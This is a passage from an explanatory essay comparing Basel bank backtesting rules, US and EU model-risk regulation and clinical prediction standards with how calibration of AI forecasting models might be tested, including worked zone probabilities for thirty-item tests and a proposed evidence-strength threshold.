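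US bank supervisors addressed slow outcomes more directly in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to compare models' forecasts with outcomes, and to add tests over shorter periods when collecting enough outcomes for a long-range forecast would take years. They didn't say how many outcomes are enough either. As with the birth-rate forecasts, the shorter tests are better as an early warning than as a replacement for testing over the full forecast period.

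### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Number of outcomes | Error tolerated | Who bears the doubt | After a middling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, whole bank | 250 days | 10.8% of accurate models leave green; 12.8% of models with 97% coverage stay in it | The bank, from five exceptions | Higher capital requirement |
| Basel, trading desk | 250 days | 52% of desks with 95% coverage stay within the 99% limit | The supervisor, up to the limit | Nothing, as the count has no middle zone |
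| Default probabilities (Casellina and colleagues) | All borrowers in the grade | 5% false alarms if defaults are independent, far more if not | The supervisor, who must show that a probability is too low | Closer review |
| Clinical prediction models | 100–200 events, or a tailored calculation | Depends on the precision chosen | The researchers, who must justify the sample | A wide interval in the published result |
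| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None set | None set | The provider declares the accuracy | None set |

The Basel Committee, unusually, settled all four points in advance. Its test isn't especially powerful, but a bank knows the penalty for seven exceptions before the year begins. Clinical researchers get much better evidence from their larger samples, yet no particular result obliges a hospital to stop using a model. An AI developer can choose the sample, the measure and the response, so it has the most room to choose them after seeing the outcomes.

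The burden of proof can also shift within one approach. The supervisor has to accept a model with four exceptions, even though it may well be inaccurate, but the bank has to defend a model with five. An equivalence test would require the bank to show from the start that its model is accurate enough, but showing coverage above 97% would take about 300 days. The Committee can be more lenient because it gets new results every quarter.

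### Thirty items under the Basel rule

The Basel Committee says how to move the boundaries for other sample sizes, by finding where the cumulative probabilities reach 95% and 99.99%. For thirty 90% intervals, the green zone would run from zero to five misses, amber from six to nine, and red from ten. If the items are independent, a model would land in each zone this often:

| True coverage | Green (0–5) | Amber (6–9) | Red (10 or more) |
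|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 7% | 0.05% |
| 85% | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 79% | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| 70% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The red zone works well, because a calibrated model would almost never miss ten times in thirty. The green zone is much less reassuring, because a model with 79% coverage would land in it more than a third of the time. The builder who loses money below 85% coverage could conclude almost nothing from a green result.

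The rule does not work for thirty 99% intervals. Amber would begin at one miss, but a calibrated model would have at least one miss 26% of the time, and a model with only 97% coverage would have none 40% of the time. The Committee's method works only when the expected number of misses is large enough for the 95% boundary to give a false-alarm rate close to 5%.

Some of the Basel procedure would carry over better than its boundaries. An evaluator can count an item as a miss if the model refuses to answer or gives an unusable interval, just as a bank counts a day without a VaR figure as a miss. The developer can explain each miss in writing. A developer can find an excuse for almost any miss, so these explanations are weak evidence on their own. But an explanation that cites a unit error or an outdated source is easy to check.

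The graded response is also worth copying. Six misses in thirty suggest 80% coverage. If the errors are normal, the intervals should have been 1.28 times as wide. The evaluator could require the developer to widen future intervals by that factor until more items resolve. A conformal adjustment would correct the width without assuming normal errors.

The banks' steady supply of outcomes and their fallback don't carry over to AI evaluation. A bank gets about twenty new results a month from the same kind of activity, and if its model fails, the standardised approach is ready to replace it. An AI evaluator may wait years for the next thirty items. Unless someone has decided beforehand who will make the forecasts if the model fails, there will be strong pressure to keep using it.

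### Should there be a fixed minimum?

A fixed minimum would stop developers from presenting a perfect record on eight items as proof of calibration. It would be easy to check and would make different developers' results easier to compare. It would also remove one incentive to test as little as possible, since a small test is more likely to miss an error. The Basel Committee has such a minimum in practice, because a bank must report a year of backtesting before its model can be approved.

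No single minimum number of test items suits every claim. A calibrated model would average 25 misses in 250 intervals at the 90% level, but only 2.5 at the 99% level. If the items come in large groups of related items, 250 of them may carry only as much information as thirty independent ones. A developer could reach a 250-item minimum by adding easy items that resolve quickly, which would make the test less relevant. For rare disasters, a high minimum would rule out every model for decades, including any that were better than the experts now making the forecasts.

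European bank regulators recently faced this problem in another part of the same rules. A bank may include a risk factor, such as the price of a particular bond, in its main model only if the bank has found enough real prices for that factor over twelve months. New bonds could fail this test no matter how often people traded them, because they hadn't existed for long enough. For new instruments, the European Commission now lets banks meet a lower requirement, proportional to the instrument's age.

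The Commission has also lowered the minimum for other risk factors to two prices. The fewer prices the bank has, the longer it must assume that it would need to sell or hedge the position. A longer period generally means more capital, so scarce data now tends to raise the bank's capital requirement instead of excluding the risk factor completely. The starting point is 250 days divided by the number of prices, which gives 10 days for 25 prices and 25 days for ten. Two prices are very little evidence, and the Commission made the change to help European banks compete, not because it had found that two were enough.

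An AI regulator could do something similar by fixing the strength of the evidence instead of the number of items. For example, it could let a model act without human review only if the 95% lower bound on its coverage was above 80%. On a test of thirty independent 90% intervals, the model could miss at most two, which a calibrated model achieves 41% of the time. A model that fell short could still give advice while an expert made each decision, and every new outcome would be used to update the bound. The regulator would have to decide how often developers could recalculate the bound, since checking after every item would require the stricter limits of a sequential test.
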